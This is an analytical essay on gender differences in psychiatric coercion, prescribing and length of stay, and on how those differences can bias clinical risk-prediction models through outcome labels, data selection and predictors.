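The evidence on seclusion is mixed. *Utilisation of coercive measures in involuntary patients admitted to two psychiatric hospitals*, a South African study, found that staff were more likely to seclude men, and cites similar results from Europe and Australia. Pingani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which seclusion and forced medication were relatively more common among women. Results for adults may not apply to younger patients. In *Children and adolescents at risk for seclusion and restraint*, which covers 782 admissions, girls were at higher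 risk than boys. Borderline personality disorder, which clinicians diagnose mostly in women and girls, multiplied the odds by 15.

In the most detailed of these studies, doctors ordered forced medication for a larger share of women than men, the opposite of the pattern for mechanical restraint. Swiss law treats repeated medication without consent separately from a single emergency dose. Doctors can order repeated medication for an involuntary patient who cannot judge the need for treatment, if going without it would seriously endanger the patient or others and nothing less invasive would work. *Treatment without consent in adult psychiatry inpatient units* (Meroni, Sentissi and colleagues, 2023) examined these orders among 4,326 inpatients in Geneva. Doctors issued them for 46 of 2,186 women (2.1%) and 25 of 2,140 men (1.2%).

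After Meroni and colleagues adjusted for age, psychosis, involuntary admission and a score for aggression at admission, women's odds of an order were still 2.22 times men's (1.31 to 3.74). The most common reason for an order was the danger patients posed to themselves, mostly through disorganised behaviour rather than self-harm. An earlier study at the same hospital had found more seclusion among men. Meroni and colleagues suggest that men are more often aggressive, and that staff respond to aggression with emergency measures instead of a longer course of medication.

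If that is right, Geneva's staff use different coercive measures on men and women, perhaps in response to different behaviour, rather than simply coercing one sex more. The ratio of 2.22 does not apply to forced medication as a whole, because the patients without an order included people who had received forced medication in an emergency.

*A longitudinal analysis of the prevalence of restrictive interventions involving women* (Fradley and Haines-Delmont, 2026) reports that, in national data for England, the number of women who experienced restraint, seclusion, segregation or other restrictive interventions rose from 4,246 in 2017–18 to 8,877 in 2024–25. The number of women detained barely changed, so the rate nearly doubled, from 187 to 371 per 1,000 detained women.

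The trend for men was similar, so this is not evidence of a widening gap. But rapid tranquillisation appeared to be more common than seclusion among women, while the reverse was true of men. Fradley and Haines-Delmont compared the sexes by looking at the trends, without a statistical test of the difference. A woman restrained at several hospitals may also be counted more than once, and better recording could account for part of the rise. The "female" category in these data is based on patients' stated gender where possible and includes trans women.

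Equal rates of coercion would not necessarily mean equal harm. *The system wasn't built for her* (Lessard, Fettous and colleagues, 2026) cites systematic reviews in which 30–60% of women in psychiatric hospitals had ever experienced partner, family or sexual violence. For these women, being held down or locked in can repeat earlier abuse. The paper also notes that women are often more critical of coercive measures than men are.

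### Changing only the patient's sex

Comparisons of hospital records do not establish whether the men and women were equally ill. A case-vignette experiment avoids this problem by giving clinicians the same written description of a patient, with the sex assigned at random. Any difference in their answers beyond chance must be a response to the patient's sex. In the causal terms used earlier, the experiment measures a direct effect.

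Borderline personality disorder involves impulsiveness and unstable emotions, relationships and self-image, and clinicians have long thought of it as mainly a women's disorder. Antisocial personality disorder, which involves disregard for other people's rights, shares some of its symptoms and is more often diagnosed in men. Özel, Karakaya and colleagues (2024), in *Gender bias of antisocial and borderline personality disorders among psychiatrists*, gave a case of each to 250 psychiatrists and trainees, most of them in Turkey. All 250 had first correctly diagnosed a case of schizophrenia.

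| Case | Wrong diagnosis if a man | Wrong diagnosis if a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Antisocial personality disorder | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 36 of 120 (30.0%) |
| Borderline personality disorder | 10 of 109 (9.2%) | 11 of 141 (7.8%) |

Of the 36 psychiatrists who misdiagnosed the antisocial woman, 35 chose borderline personality disorder. Nine of the ten who misdiagnosed the antisocial man made the same mistake, so psychiatrists confused the two disorders in both patients, but much more often in the woman. The researchers had also expected psychiatrists to miss borderline personality disorder more often in a man, but the results do not support this. The experiment is good evidence of bias against recognising antisocial personality disorder in women, but not of a general tendency to give men and women different diagnoses.

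Clinicians who take a patient's sex into account are not always stereotyping. *Clinician perception of pathological narcissism in females* (Green, MacLean and Charles, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which trainee clinicians read either a clear case or one that mixed features of borderline and narcissistic personality disorder. The patient's sex made no difference to how they diagnosed the clear cases. In the mixed case, they chose borderline more often for a woman and narcissistic more often for a man. The researchers thought the trainees were more likely to be drawing on their knowledge of how common each disorder is in each sex than on gender stereotypes.

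A risk model that uses sex as a predictor also relies on known rates for each sex. But if those rates come from earlier biased diagnoses, each new diagnosis helps to confirm them.

Green and colleagues' own experiment is less convincing. They asked 108 clinicians to rate possible diagnoses for a patient with "vulnerable" narcissism, which involves shame and hypersensitivity more than boasting. They report in their abstract that clinicians gave women higher borderline ratings, but a more detailed comparison in the results shows no significant difference. The male and female versions of the case also differed in some details related to gender roles, so the clinicians were not responding to sex alone.

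These experiments concern diagnosis, which is only one step towards admission or coercion. The mistake in the Turkish study, confusing one personality disorder with another, might not change the decision to admit. In South London, only 19% of patients with a personality disorder entered hospital involuntarily, and mixing up two personality disorders matters less than mistaking psychosis for either. The mistake could still change a patient's treatment. Özel and colleagues point out that services often exclude people with antisocial personality disorder, so a misdiagnosed woman might be offered therapy that a correctly diagnosed man is refused, although it may not suit her.

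Researchers could test perceived danger in the same way, by describing a patient who shouts and throws a chair, changing only the patient's sex, and asking clinicians how dangerous the patient seems and whether they would admit them. Perceived danger matters because, as Meroni and colleagues note from earlier research, staff are considerably more likely to use coercion when a patient endangers others. A gap in the danger ratings would show that clinicians read the same behaviour differently in men and women, but not how much of the gap in actual restraint this explains.

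Written cases leave out much of what shapes decisions on a ward. The Turkish survey took five to eight minutes, offered four possible diagnoses and affected no patient's care. A nurse on a night shift sees the patient's build and hears their voice, and may have few colleagues to help. If staff restrain a large man because they cannot hold him safely, a vignette that changes only the word "woman" to "man" may not capture the reason. The bias could also be stronger on wards than in written cases, since real cases are often more ambiguous than textbook ones.

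### What remains after adjustment

Men's higher rate of involuntary admission does not clearly persist after adjustment for illness and circumstances. The difference shrank in Piedmont, and in South London women had slightly higher adjusted odds. In Geneva, women still had higher odds of repeated medication without consent after adjustment, but this finding comes from 71 patients at one hospital. The difference in mechanical restraint is large, but the studies that found it did not adjust for aggression.

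A difference that remains after adjustment may still be due to needs that nobody recorded. For example, patients who do not recognise that they are ill are more likely to refuse treatment. If not recognising their illness doubled patients' risk of involuntary admission, and affected 40% of women and 31% of men among otherwise similar patients, women's risk would be about 7% higher than men's. That would be enough to produce the whole adjusted gap in South London without any unfairness by clinicians.

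The gap in Geneva is harder to explain this way. A factor that made an order five times as likely would have to affect 40% of women and only 4% of men to produce a ratio of 2.2. But the true ratio could be as low as 1.3, which the same factor would produce if it affected 40% of women and 25% of men.

Comparisons among detained patients can also mislead if clinicians apply different thresholds for detaining men and women. Suppose clinicians detain men who are moderately ill but women only when they are severely ill. The women on the ward will then be more ill on average, so staff who treat equally ill patients alike will use more coercion on women. A study like the one in Stockholm would find a higher risk of coercion for women, although the unequal treatment happened at admission. Adjusting for diagnosis would not remove the difference, because severity can vary widely among people with the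 same diagnosis.

Biased diagnoses can also hide a gap between men and women, as in the hypothetical service where clinicians overdiagnosed anxiety in women. A stronger test would use assessments of symptoms and danger made before the decision to admit or restrain, by people not involved in it. They could rate some symptoms from interview transcripts with the patient's sex removed, but they could not judge physical threat that way.

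## Differences in medication and length of stay

Doctors in Geneva ordered repeated medication without consent for 71 patients. Ordinary prescriptions affect far more people, and length of stay applies to every inpatient, so a model learns much more from these than from coercive measures. Prescriptions and length of stay often differ between men and women. Different medication can be good care, though, because the same dose can produce different blood levels in a man and a woman, and some drugs can harm a fetus.

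### Who gets which drugs

Benzodiazepines are sedatives that doctors prescribe mainly for anxiety and insomnia, and in most national figures women get more of them than men. The American monthly prescribing rate in March 2021 was 4.91% for women and 2.66% for men, according to *Trends in the Use of Benzodiazepines, Z-Hypnotics, and Serotonergic Drugs*. In Estonia, 36.5 of every 1,000 females and 18.5 of every 1,000 males used a benzodiazepine in an average month, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic and the use of benzodiazepines and benzodiazepine-related drugs*. Women and girls made up 69.6% of the Lithuanian patients in *Impact of policy measures targeting benzodiazepines and Benzodiazepine-related drugs in Lithuania*.

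In England, 1.09 million female and 743,000 male patients received at least one sleeping or anxiety drug in 2024–25, according to NHSBSA (2025), the authority that processes NHS prescriptions. Among patients under 20, more males (about 124,000) than females (about 73,000) received one. The gap is wider for antidepressants. Independent Pharmacist's *Prescribing of mental health medicines in England on the rise, figures show* gives official totals of 5.9 million female and 3.2 million male patients for 2025–26.

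None of these figures compares equally ill men and women. Even age distorts them, because women live longer and older people use more of these drugs. Torrubia-Pérez, Panisello-Tafalla and colleagues (2026), in *Gender differences in psychotropic medication prescribing in a rural area of Catalonia*, came closer with the primary care records of 32,748 adults who had a diagnosis such as anxiety, depression or a sleep disorder. They adjusted for age, diagnosis and the number of psychiatric drugs each patient was taking. An odds ratio above 1 means that women were more likely to have the drug:

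| Drug class | Men | Women | Odds ratio before adjustment | Odds ratio after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety drugs | 32.8% | 40.2% | 1.38 | 1.29 (1.22–1.36) |
| Antidepressants | 23.9% | 35.5% | 1.75 | 1.52 (1.43–1.60) |
| Mood stabilisers | 8.9% | 9.6% | 1.09 | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) |
| Antipsychotics | 5.7% | 4.6% | 0.80 | 0.68 (0.61–0.76) |

The last of the three adjustments, for the number of drugs a patient takes, is questionable because that number is a result of prescribing. Holding it constant also means that a gender difference in one drug class affects the differences in others. If a man and a woman each take one drug, and hers is more likely to be an antidepressant, his is more likely to be something else. That may be why the gap in antipsychotics grew after adjustment.

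The Catalan records also did not show how severe the symptoms were. Torrubia-Pérez and colleagues cite an earlier study in the Basque Country, where women's use of psychiatric drugs was still 52% higher than men's after adjustment for symptoms and medical visits. This is better evidence that illness alone does not explain the gap, although it does not identify the cause.

It is also unclear which sex gets worse care. About 52% of the Catalan men and 43% of the women had a diagnosis but no psychiatric drug. Torrubia-Pérez and colleagues suspect that doctors medicate women's distress too readily, but the figures would look the same if doctors prescribed correctly for women but neglected men. The records did not include psychological therapy, so a man without a prescription could have been seeing a therapist or getting no help.

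Among people with a new diagnosis of depression, the gap is much smaller. *The influence of general practitioner and patient sex* (Jufresa-Blanch, Carrilero and García-Altés, 2023) followed 87,629 such patients, also in Catalonia. Women's odds of getting an antidepressant at diagnosis were 1.11 times men's with a male general practitioner (GP) and 1.13 times men's with a female GP. In unadjusted figures, male GPs prescribed antidepressants to 57% of women and 54% of men. The rural study's figures include prescriptions for other conditions, and its wider gap could also reflect how long men and women keep taking a drug once they start.

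A higher rate of antidepressant prescribing is not clearly better care. Jufresa-Blanch and colleagues note that guidelines advise GPs to observe the patient first and to offer psychological treatment before or alongside drugs.

### Where men get more, or nobody does

The pattern for benzodiazepines and sleeping drugs can reverse in younger patients. *Psychotropic dispensing in Greek adolescents and young adults* reports that females had slightly higher odds than males of getting a benzodiazepine for anxiety (odds ratio 1.03), but lower odds of getting one for sleep (0.74). They had higher odds of getting the most common type of antidepressant (1.15) and much lower odds of getting newer antipsychotics (0.59). A single figure for all psychiatric medication would hide these opposite differences.

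Diagnosis also matters. *Factors That Influence Prescribing in Borderline Personality Disorder* reviews two Spanish studies in which men with the disorder received antipsychotics more often than women. The results for benzodiazepines differed. In the first study, women's odds of receiving them were 0.63 times men's, while in the second, older women were more likely to receive them. Women made up 85.8% of the second study's patients, so it had few men for comparison.

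In England, more female than male patients received antipsychotics in most age bands in 2025–26. These figures count patients, so they do not show whether women and men with the same illness receive antipsychotics at different rates. Doctors also prescribe antipsychotics for conditions other than schizophrenia.

*Gender Differences in the Psychopharmacological Treatment of Forensic In-Patients With Schizophrenia* found hardly any difference in medication between 29 men and 29 women in a forensic hospital, which treats people who have come through the criminal justice system. Both groups took similar numbers of antipsychotics, antidepressants and benzodiazepines, and similar antipsychotic doses, but the women received more long-acting injections of newer antipsychotics. A study this small can detect only large differences, so it is weak evidence that treatment was equal.

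An auditor can also find gender gaps in opposite directions depending on whether they count new prescriptions or measure the typical length of treatment. *Association between initial benzodiazepine prescribing patterns and time to benzodiazepine discontinuation* covers 1.8 million people who started a benzodiazepine, 62.6% of them female. Despite this large gap in starting, women stopped slightly sooner, after a median of 16 days compared with 19 for men.

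### Does the doctor's gender matter?

In Catalonia, the prescribing gap between female and male patients was practically the same for male GPs (odds ratio 1.11) and female GPs (1.13). It should have been wider for male GPs if male doctors medicate women because they see them as emotional. Female GPs were less likely to prescribe antidepressants overall, with odds 0.86 times those of male GPs.

Results for benzodiazepines conflict. Among 2.1 million Taiwanese patients with a psychiatric disorder, women's odds of being prescribed one were 1.08 times men's, and the cumulative dose was highest for women who saw male prescribers. In Florida's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, men were 1.16 times as likely as women to be prescribed one. Male prescribers prescribed benzodiazepines more than female prescribers did in both places, but the difference in Taiwan was slight (an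 odds ratio of 1.06), and in samples this large even tiny differences are statistically significant.

Patients also choose their doctors to some extent. If women with severe anxiety preferred female doctors, a comparison of male and female doctors would partly be a comparison of their patients. Jufresa-Blanch and colleagues conclude that GPs of both sexes act on biases and stereotypes. Their data would fit equally well if women had more severe depression at diagnosis or accepted prescriptions more willingly. The researchers adjusted for patients' general health, but not for the severity of their depression.

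A vignette experiment like those on personality disorders could separate bias from these other explanations, but it would not reproduce the pressure on a clinician when a patient asks for relief that night.

### Unequal doses with a biological reason

Clozapine is an antipsychotic for people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. Treating women and men equally can mean prescribing them different doses of it, because the same dose tends to produce higher blood levels in women. *The Impact of Sex and Age on Antipsychotic Serum Concentrations* analysed 34,761 blood samples from 2,548 patients on the drug and found that women had higher levels for a given dose at all ages. Without adjusting for dose, the average level was 372 micrograms per litre in women and 350 in men, and the difference was clear only in patients under 45.

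According to the review *Following the Action of Atypical Antipsychotic Clozapine*, women's clozapine levels are about 20–25% higher than men's at the same dose, even after adjustment for smoking, body weight and age. One model predicts that women need doses about 22% lower than comparable men to reach the usual target of 350 micrograms per litre. If a man reaches that target on 400 milligrams a day, a comparable woman would need about 312 milligrams. At the man's dose, she would reach about 450 micrograms per litre, assuming levels rise in proportion to dose.

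Psychiatrists in Japan seem to have adjusted for this. In *Personalized Prediction of Clozapine Treatment Response Using Therapeutic Drug Monitoring Data*, 100 men ended up taking an average of 344 milligrams a day and 67 women 295, and their blood levels did not differ significantly. An auditor who looked only at doses would conclude that the women were undertreated.

The forensic patients with schizophrenia may be an example of the opposite error. The men and women were on equivalent doses, but if their drugs behaved like clozapine, the women were exposed to more of the active substance. *Antipsychotic medication for women with schizophrenia spectrum disorders* notes that no sex-specific guidelines exist for prescribing antipsychotics, so psychiatrists have to adjust doses for sex themselves.

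In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended starting dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women, from 10 to 5 milligrams for standard tablets, because women were more likely than men to have enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair driving. Critics still dispute the decision. They accept that women clear zolpidem more slowly on average, but argue that this has not been shown to make them worse drivers than men on the same dose, and that too low a dose leaves insomnia untreated.

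The reason for treating women differently is much stronger for valproate, a mood stabiliser used in bipolar disorder and epilepsy. About one in ten babies exposed to it in the womb has a birth defect, and three or four in ten have developmental problems. Doctors should therefore prescribe it less often to women who could become pregnant, but this reason does not apply to a woman of 70. Valproate can also reduce men's fertility, and since 2024 British rules have required two specialists to agree before anyone under 55 starts it.

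The Catalan study found no gender gap in mood stabilisers as a class, but doctors could still have been following such advice by giving women less valproate and more of another mood stabiliser. An auditor needs to know the individual drug, the patient's age and often the dose to judge whether a difference is justified.

### Why fewer women get clozapine

Men get clozapine more often than women. In Germany in 2022, doctors prescribed it to 79.2 per 100,000 males and 51.5 per 100,000 females, according to *Clozapine prescribing in Germany*. *Association between antipsychotic/antidepressant drug treatments and hospital admissions in schizophrenia* reports that, among people with schizophrenia in an older case register, 30.1% of men and 21.9% of women had taken it at some point.

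Part of this gap could reflect a difference in need. *Sex differences in schizophrenia-spectrum diagnoses*, based on 30 years of Italian outpatient records, found that women were less likely to get clozapine but also functioned better and were less likely to have been in a psychiatric hospital. If fewer women than men have schizophrenia that does not respond to other drugs, fewer should be on clozapine.

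A fairer comparison includes only patients whose illness has resisted other drugs. *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Treatment in Women with Schizophrenia* describes a South London study in which 77% of these women and 85% of these men got clozapine. The clozapine review also cites a European registry of 1,402 patients, in which women's odds of getting the drug were one third lower than men's after adjustment for age and severity. Differences in need therefore probably explain some but not all of the gap.

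The review attributes the rest to psychiatrists' caution about fertility, pregnancy and weight gain, since it found no evidence that clozapine works less well in women. *Antipsychotic medication for women with schizophrenia spectrum disorders* puts more weight on patients' own choices, reporting that women often find weight gain harder to accept than men do and that this affects whether they take a drug at all.

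Researchers disagree about whether side effects are a good reason. *Sex differences in schizophrenia* reports that women tend to have fewer side effects from clozapine, and that men have more blood disorders and heart muscle damage. But *Clozapine (and norclozapine) concentrations are correlated with functioning, disability and side-effects* found more side effects in women. Patients in that study took clozapine without routine monitoring of their blood levels. If psychiatrists gave women doses suited to men, the women's levels would have been higher, which could explain the result. Women would then need a lower dose rather than a different drug.

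The evidence on weight gain is mixed. *Sex differences in schizophrenia* describes women as more prone to it on antipsychotics in general. But *A systematic review on sex differences in adverse drug reactions* cites a trial of the antipsychotic olanzapine in which body mass index rose by 1.48 points in men and 0.24 in women.

Whether the gap is unfair depends largely on who made the decision. If a woman is offered clozapine and turns it down because of the weight gain, she has made her own choice. But if her psychiatrist never mentions it, assuming she would mind the weight gain, she may miss the most effective treatment for her illness. A prescribing record would show no clozapine in either case, so services would have to record offers and refusals as well as prescriptions to tell the two apart.

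### Longer stays for women in some hospitals and for men in others

Women tend to stay longer than men in some kinds of psychiatric care and leave sooner in others, according to four studies. *Pattern of inpatient care for depression* (Fugger, Waldhör et al., 2020) analysed 232,289 Austrian admissions, and *Hospitalizations with post-traumatic stress disorder in France between 2013 and 2022* (Demesmaeker, Dufrenois et al., 2025) used national hospital records. *Factors affecting length of stay in forensic hospital setting* (Davoren, Byrne et al., 2015) followed 279 admissions to Ireland's only secure forensic hospital, and *Short stays, high needs* (Páv, Pekara et al., 2025) surveyed 753 men and 85 women in Czech forensic care.

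| Patients | Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, depression | Mean stay | 17.4 days | 18.6 days |
| France, post-traumatic stress disorder | Median full-time psychiatric stay | 11 days | 16 days |
| Ireland, forensic hospital | Median stay | 60 days | 24 days |
| Czech Republic, forensic care | Mean stay | 1,358 days | 893 days |

Men also stayed longer in South Korea. Chung (2010), in *Psychiatric inpatient expenditures and public health insurance programmes*, examined the records of 160,465 psychiatric inpatients from 2005 and 2006 and mentions that men's stays were 16% longer. The study was about spending, and Chung gives this figure in the discussion without the supporting analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the sample size might suggest.

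The four comparisons in the table do not adjust for differences between the men and women. The choice of average also matters, because a few very long stays can pull up the mean. In the Irish hospital, men's median stay was 2.5 times women's, but their mean stay was only 1.5 times as long (304 days against 203). The longest stay in the Czech survey was a man's, at almost 42 years. That survey overrepresents long stays because it counted the patients who were in hospital at one time, and someone who stays ten years is far more likely to be there on a given day than someone who stays a month.

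### Diagnosis and severity

Differences in diagnosis can produce a gap in length of stay between women and men, and among patients with the same diagnosis, either group can have longer stays. Fugger and colleagues found longer stays for women with depression, but they cite earlier Austrian research in which women with bipolar depression had shorter stays than men.

Severity as psychiatrists recorded it does not fully explain the Austrian gap. Women stayed one to two days longer than men for moderate depression (15.8 days against 14.8), severe depression (20.3 against 19.0) and depression with psychotic symptoms (24.1 against 22.4). But these categories are broad, so the women in each could still have been more ill than the men. Demesmaeker and colleagues suggest that more severe illness in women may explain the French gap, but their records contained no measure of severity.

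In Ireland, differences in how much security patients needed largely explained the gap. Before each admission, clinicians scored this need using factors such as the seriousness of past violence and the risk of absconding. Men had higher scores on average, and patients with higher scores stayed longer. Once Davoren and colleagues adjusted for this score and age, gender no longer had a significant effect on length of stay. Patients with an adjustment disorder, a short-lived reaction to stress, had a median stay of 14 days, compared with 67 for those with schizophrenia or a similar illness. Length of stay also varied with legal status, and prisoners who needed treatment usually left much sooner than people found not guilty by reason of insanity.

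Clinicians made these security ratings before admission, so a patient's behaviour in hospital could not have influenced the ratings. But if clinicians overestimated the danger from men, adjusting for the ratings would hide that bias. With only 47 admissions of women, the analysis could also have missed a moderate difference.

### Wards, homes and insurance

The type of facility can affect length of stay as much as the illness does. In France, 52.4% of women's psychiatric hospitalisations for post-traumatic stress disorder were in private facilities, compared with 29.2% of men's. If the average stay were 20 days in private facilities and 10 in public ones for both sexes, women would average 15.2 days overall and men 12.9, although no facility treated them differently. In French general hospitals, where the disorder was often a secondary diagnosis, the median stay was four days for both sexes.

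Czech women in forensic care face a shortage of suitable wards. Men can go to specialised units, such as those for sex offenders, while women usually go to general psychiatric wards. Páv and colleagues found many unmet needs, particularly among women. A woman's shorter stay may therefore mean that she recovered faster, or that the hospital had no long programme to offer her. Sexual offences are also linked to longer stays in Czech forensic care, which could raise the average for men. Páv and colleagues also cite a Dutch forensic study in which men and women stayed about equally long, averaging 55.7 and 54.9 months.

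Money and family support are a more likely explanation in Korea. About 47% of male inpatients and 35% of female inpatients relied on public aid for the poor. Hospitals received a daily fee for these patients, which gave them a reason to keep their beds full. Families paid little or nothing for hospital care but paid the full cost of care at home. Chung suggests that families and community services also found mentally ill men harder to look after, and that the authorities placed homeless people with mental illness, most of them men, in hospitals.

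The Korean evidence is two decades old, and Korean hospitals kept psychiatric patients for an average of 90 days in 2005, more than 12 times as long as American hospitals did. The 16% figure is therefore a poor guide to other countries. The same mechanism could still operate wherever men are more likely than women to lack a home or someone to take them in.

### What a longer stay can mean

A longer stay may give a patient time to recover, reflect a more serious illness, or result from a wait for housing. Suppose men and women on a ward all need 15 days of treatment, but a quarter of the men then wait there another 20 days for somewhere to live. Men stay 20 days on average and women 15, but the men receive no extra treatment, and those who wait lose 20 days of freedom.

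On another ward, men and women both need 14 days in hospital. Women stay the full 14 days, but staff discharge men after 10, and 40% of the men come back for another 10. The average stay is 14 days for women and 10 for men, although both average 14 days in hospital over the whole episode. Fugger and colleagues could not rule out this pattern in Austria, because their anonymous data did not link repeated admissions of the same person. They worry that men report fewer symptoms and therefore go home too early. If so, women's longer stays are a sign of better care.

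Evidence from general medicine is mixed on whether shorter stays are worse. Davoren and colleagues cite a Swiss study of heart failure in which longer stays were associated with better care, and an American study in which hospitals began sending unstable patients home earlier after a change in how they were paid. Other studies found no harm from similar changes. In forensic care, keeping a patient too long and releasing one too early are both more serious errors. A patient who stays too long loses months or years of liberty, and official inquiries into killings by former patients have criticised hospitals for letting people out too soon.

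Total days in hospital do not show why men and women stay for different lengths of time. A more useful record would include the date clinicians judged the patient ready to leave, the reason for any delay after that, and whether the patient was readmitted. If men became ready as quickly as women but waited longer for housing, the hospital would need to fix a discharge problem. A shorter stay for men would be a problem if they were leaving before they were ready and returning more often.

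## How gender differences in care enter a model

Risk models use data on prescriptions, restraints and days in hospital. The Danish model that predicts involuntary admission "has learned from past treatment of thousands of patients", one of its developers says in Aarhus University's *Artificial intelligence can predict involuntary admission and pave the way for prevention*. If that treatment differed between men and women without good reason, the difference can enter the model through the event it predicts, the selection of patients for the data, or what staff wrote about them.

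### Labels that record a decision

Some labels record clinicians' decisions, such as involuntary admission, prescription or restraint, while others record what happened to the patient, such as an overdose. A decision depends partly on who makes it and how the patient came to them. If a very ill woman agrees to come into hospital and an equally ill man refuses, only the man can be admitted involuntarily.

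*Predicting involuntary hospitalization in psychiatry* examined 25,584 admissions in the Swiss canton of Vaud. Its simplest model used three facts to predict whether an admission was involuntary: aggressive behaviour, the main diagnosis and who had referred the patient. Its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the referrer is not a symptom, equally ill men and women could have different chances of involuntary admission if emergency doctors referred more of the men and family doctors more of the women.

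Which sex is coerced more often may depend on local practice. *Machine Learning*, a paper on risk factors for coercion, cites six studies that linked coercion to male gender and two that linked it to female gender. The same modelling method could therefore rank men higher when trained on coercion at one hospital and women higher when trained at another.

The best-known case of label bias in health care concerns race. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an American algorithm that used health care costs as a stand-in for need when allocating extra care. It gave Black patients lower priority than equally ill white patients.

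An invented example shows how an audit can miss this kind of bias. Suppose 100 women and 100 men need intensive help. Clinicians recognise the need in 60 women and 90 men, and only those patients have the recorded event.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 100 | 100 |
| In need, with a recorded event | 60 | 90 |
| Flagged, with a recorded event | 48 | 72 |
| Flagged, in need but without a recorded event | 12 | 3 |
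| True positive rate according to an audit | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all patients in need whom the model flags | 60% | 75% |

An auditor would report equal detection, although the model misses 40 women in need and only 25 men. The auditor cannot find the mistake in the records, because the records do not distinguish the 40 women whom clinicians overlooked from women who needed no care.

The model flags 30% of the overlooked patients of either sex (12 of 40 women and 3 of 10 men). Women do worse because clinicians overlooked more of them. If r is the share of patients in need whom clinicians recognised, then

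share of need detected = 0.8 × r + 0.3 × (1 − r)

which gives 60% for women (r = 0.6) and 75% for men (r = 0.9).

The gap appears when clinicians overlook a particular kind of patient, such as quiet women with psychosis, because the model then learns that such patients rarely have the event and is less likely to flag them. If clinicians had overlooked women at random, those women's records would resemble those of the women they hadn't overlooked, and the model would flag about 80% of them too, though it would still underestimate women's risk.

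The audit also treats some correct flags as mistakes. Suppose the model flags another 40 women and 40 men who do not need help. Then 60 of its 100 flags on women are correct, but the audit counts only 48 as correct. For men, 75 of 115 flags are correct and the audit counts 72. The positive predictive value appears to be 48% for women and 63% for men, but is actually 60% and 65%. A hospital that raised the women's threshold to close the apparent gap would miss even more women in need.

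### Suicide attempts and suicide deaths

A label that records what happened to the patient depends less on clinicians' decisions, but the choice of event can still determine which sex the model flags more. In most countries, women attempt suicide more often than men, and men die by suicide more often than women, largely because men tend to use more lethal methods. Suppose a service has 10,000 patients of each sex and records these events in a year:

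| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fatal attempts treated in hospital | 60 | 100 |
| Deaths by suicide | 6 | 2 |
| Either | 66 | 102 |

An accurate model of attempts would give women a higher average risk than men, while an accurate model of deaths would do the opposite. A model that combined the two events would behave much like the model of attempts, because 160 of the 168 events are attempts. It would usually flag more women, although three quarters of the people who died were men.

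Which label to use depends on the purpose of the flag. Better records would not settle the choice, because nothing here has been recorded wrongly. If a service wants to prevent deaths but trains its model on attempts, it may direct most of its help to women. Developers often have reason to use attempts, since deaths are too rare to train on. *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events*, for example, reports an AUROC of 0.83 for non-fatal events in the 180 days after an emergency mental health visit. That figure does not show how well the model would identify men who go on to die.

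### Who gets into the data

People who avoid services are missing from the records or appear in them only in a crisis. *Transdiagnostic early warning score for psychiatric hospitalisation* (Taquet, Fazel and Rush, 2025) used records from 20 healthcare organisations, but only for patients with at least five ratings of severity and five of functioning over six months before any hospital stay. The score requires repeated ratings because it measures how unstable a patient's condition is. If men attend less regularly than women, fewer men will qualify, and those who do may differ from the men who turn up later in an emergency.

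The Danish model uses a different filter, which excludes patients who had an involuntary admission in the previous two years. When Perfalk and colleagues dropped this rule in a secondary analysis, events in the training data rose from 1,395 to 6,003, so the rule had removed more than three quarters of them. If clinicians are quicker to admit men involuntarily, the rule removes a larger share of high-risk men than of high-risk women. The training data would then show a smaller gap between the sexes than exists in the hospital as a whole.

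Referral can affect the data even earlier. Men have been diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) up to about twice as often as women. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, note that services miss the condition or diagnose it late more often in women, and that men and women with ADHD have fairly similar symptoms in recent adult samples. Researchers therefore increasingly question how much of the gap comes from referral and diagnosis.

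### How clinicians measure and describe symptoms

Men and women who reach a service may still get different records for similar illnesses. McCalla and colleagues cite research in which clinicians diagnosed depression more often in women than in men with identical symptoms. Depressed men are also more likely than depressed women to be irritable or aggressive, or to misuse alcohol or drugs, and standard questionnaires measure these signs less well than sadness. A depressed man could therefore appear in the data as a violent patient or a heavy drinker.

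The list of predictors that Perfalk and colleagues published shows how many openings there are for such differences:

| Predictors in the Danish model | Number | How a gender difference could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 2 | Clinicians admit one sex more readily |
| Hospital contacts | 16 | One sex seeks help later |
| Diagnoses | 112 | Clinicians name the same symptoms differently |
| Medication | 160 | Doctors prescribe differently for the same illness |
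| Coercive measures | 140 | Staff respond differently to the same behaviour |
| Rating scales | 80 | Staff score the same behaviour differently |
| Blood tests | 184 | Doctors order a test more often for one sex |
| Clinical notes | 1,134 | Staff describe men and women differently |

Most of the numbers are large because the researchers measured the same thing over several periods, from the last 10 days to the last year, and in several ways, such as whether it happened and how often.

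The table lists possible routes, but some known biases may have no route into a particular model. In the Turkish experiment on personality disorders, psychiatrists often mistook antisocial personality disorder for borderline personality disorder when the patient was a woman. The Danish model groups both diagnoses with histrionic personality disorder, so this mistake would not change its diagnosis predictors, although the notes and prescriptions might differ.

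Missed ADHD is more likely to matter. The simpler of the two Danish models is an elastic net, which gives each predictor a single weight. In this model, a diagnosis from the group that includes ADHD raises the estimated risk. A woman with undiagnosed ADHD would not get that increase. But the group also includes other childhood disorders and unspecified mental disorders, so the effect of ADHD itself is unclear.

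Recent clozapine treatment lowers the estimated risk in the elastic net model, but women are less likely than men to get the drug, even when other drugs have not worked. If clozapine prevents crises, an untreated woman is at higher risk and her higher estimate is correct. The unfairness would then lie in her treatment, and a hospital that lowered her estimate would hide the consequences. But if psychiatrists mainly give clozapine to patients who are reliable about blood tests, getting the drug may partly be a sign of stability. A stable woman whose psychiatrist never offered it would then get too high an estimate.

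*Interpersonal Problems as Mediators* gives another reason to be cautious about diagnoses. Clinicians diagnose several personality disorders at different rates in men and women, but the study found a gender difference in severity only for narcissistic personality disorder. This mismatch is weak evidence of bias, because the sample included only people with a diagnosis and so left out those whom clinicians had missed.

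### Earlier coercion as a predictor

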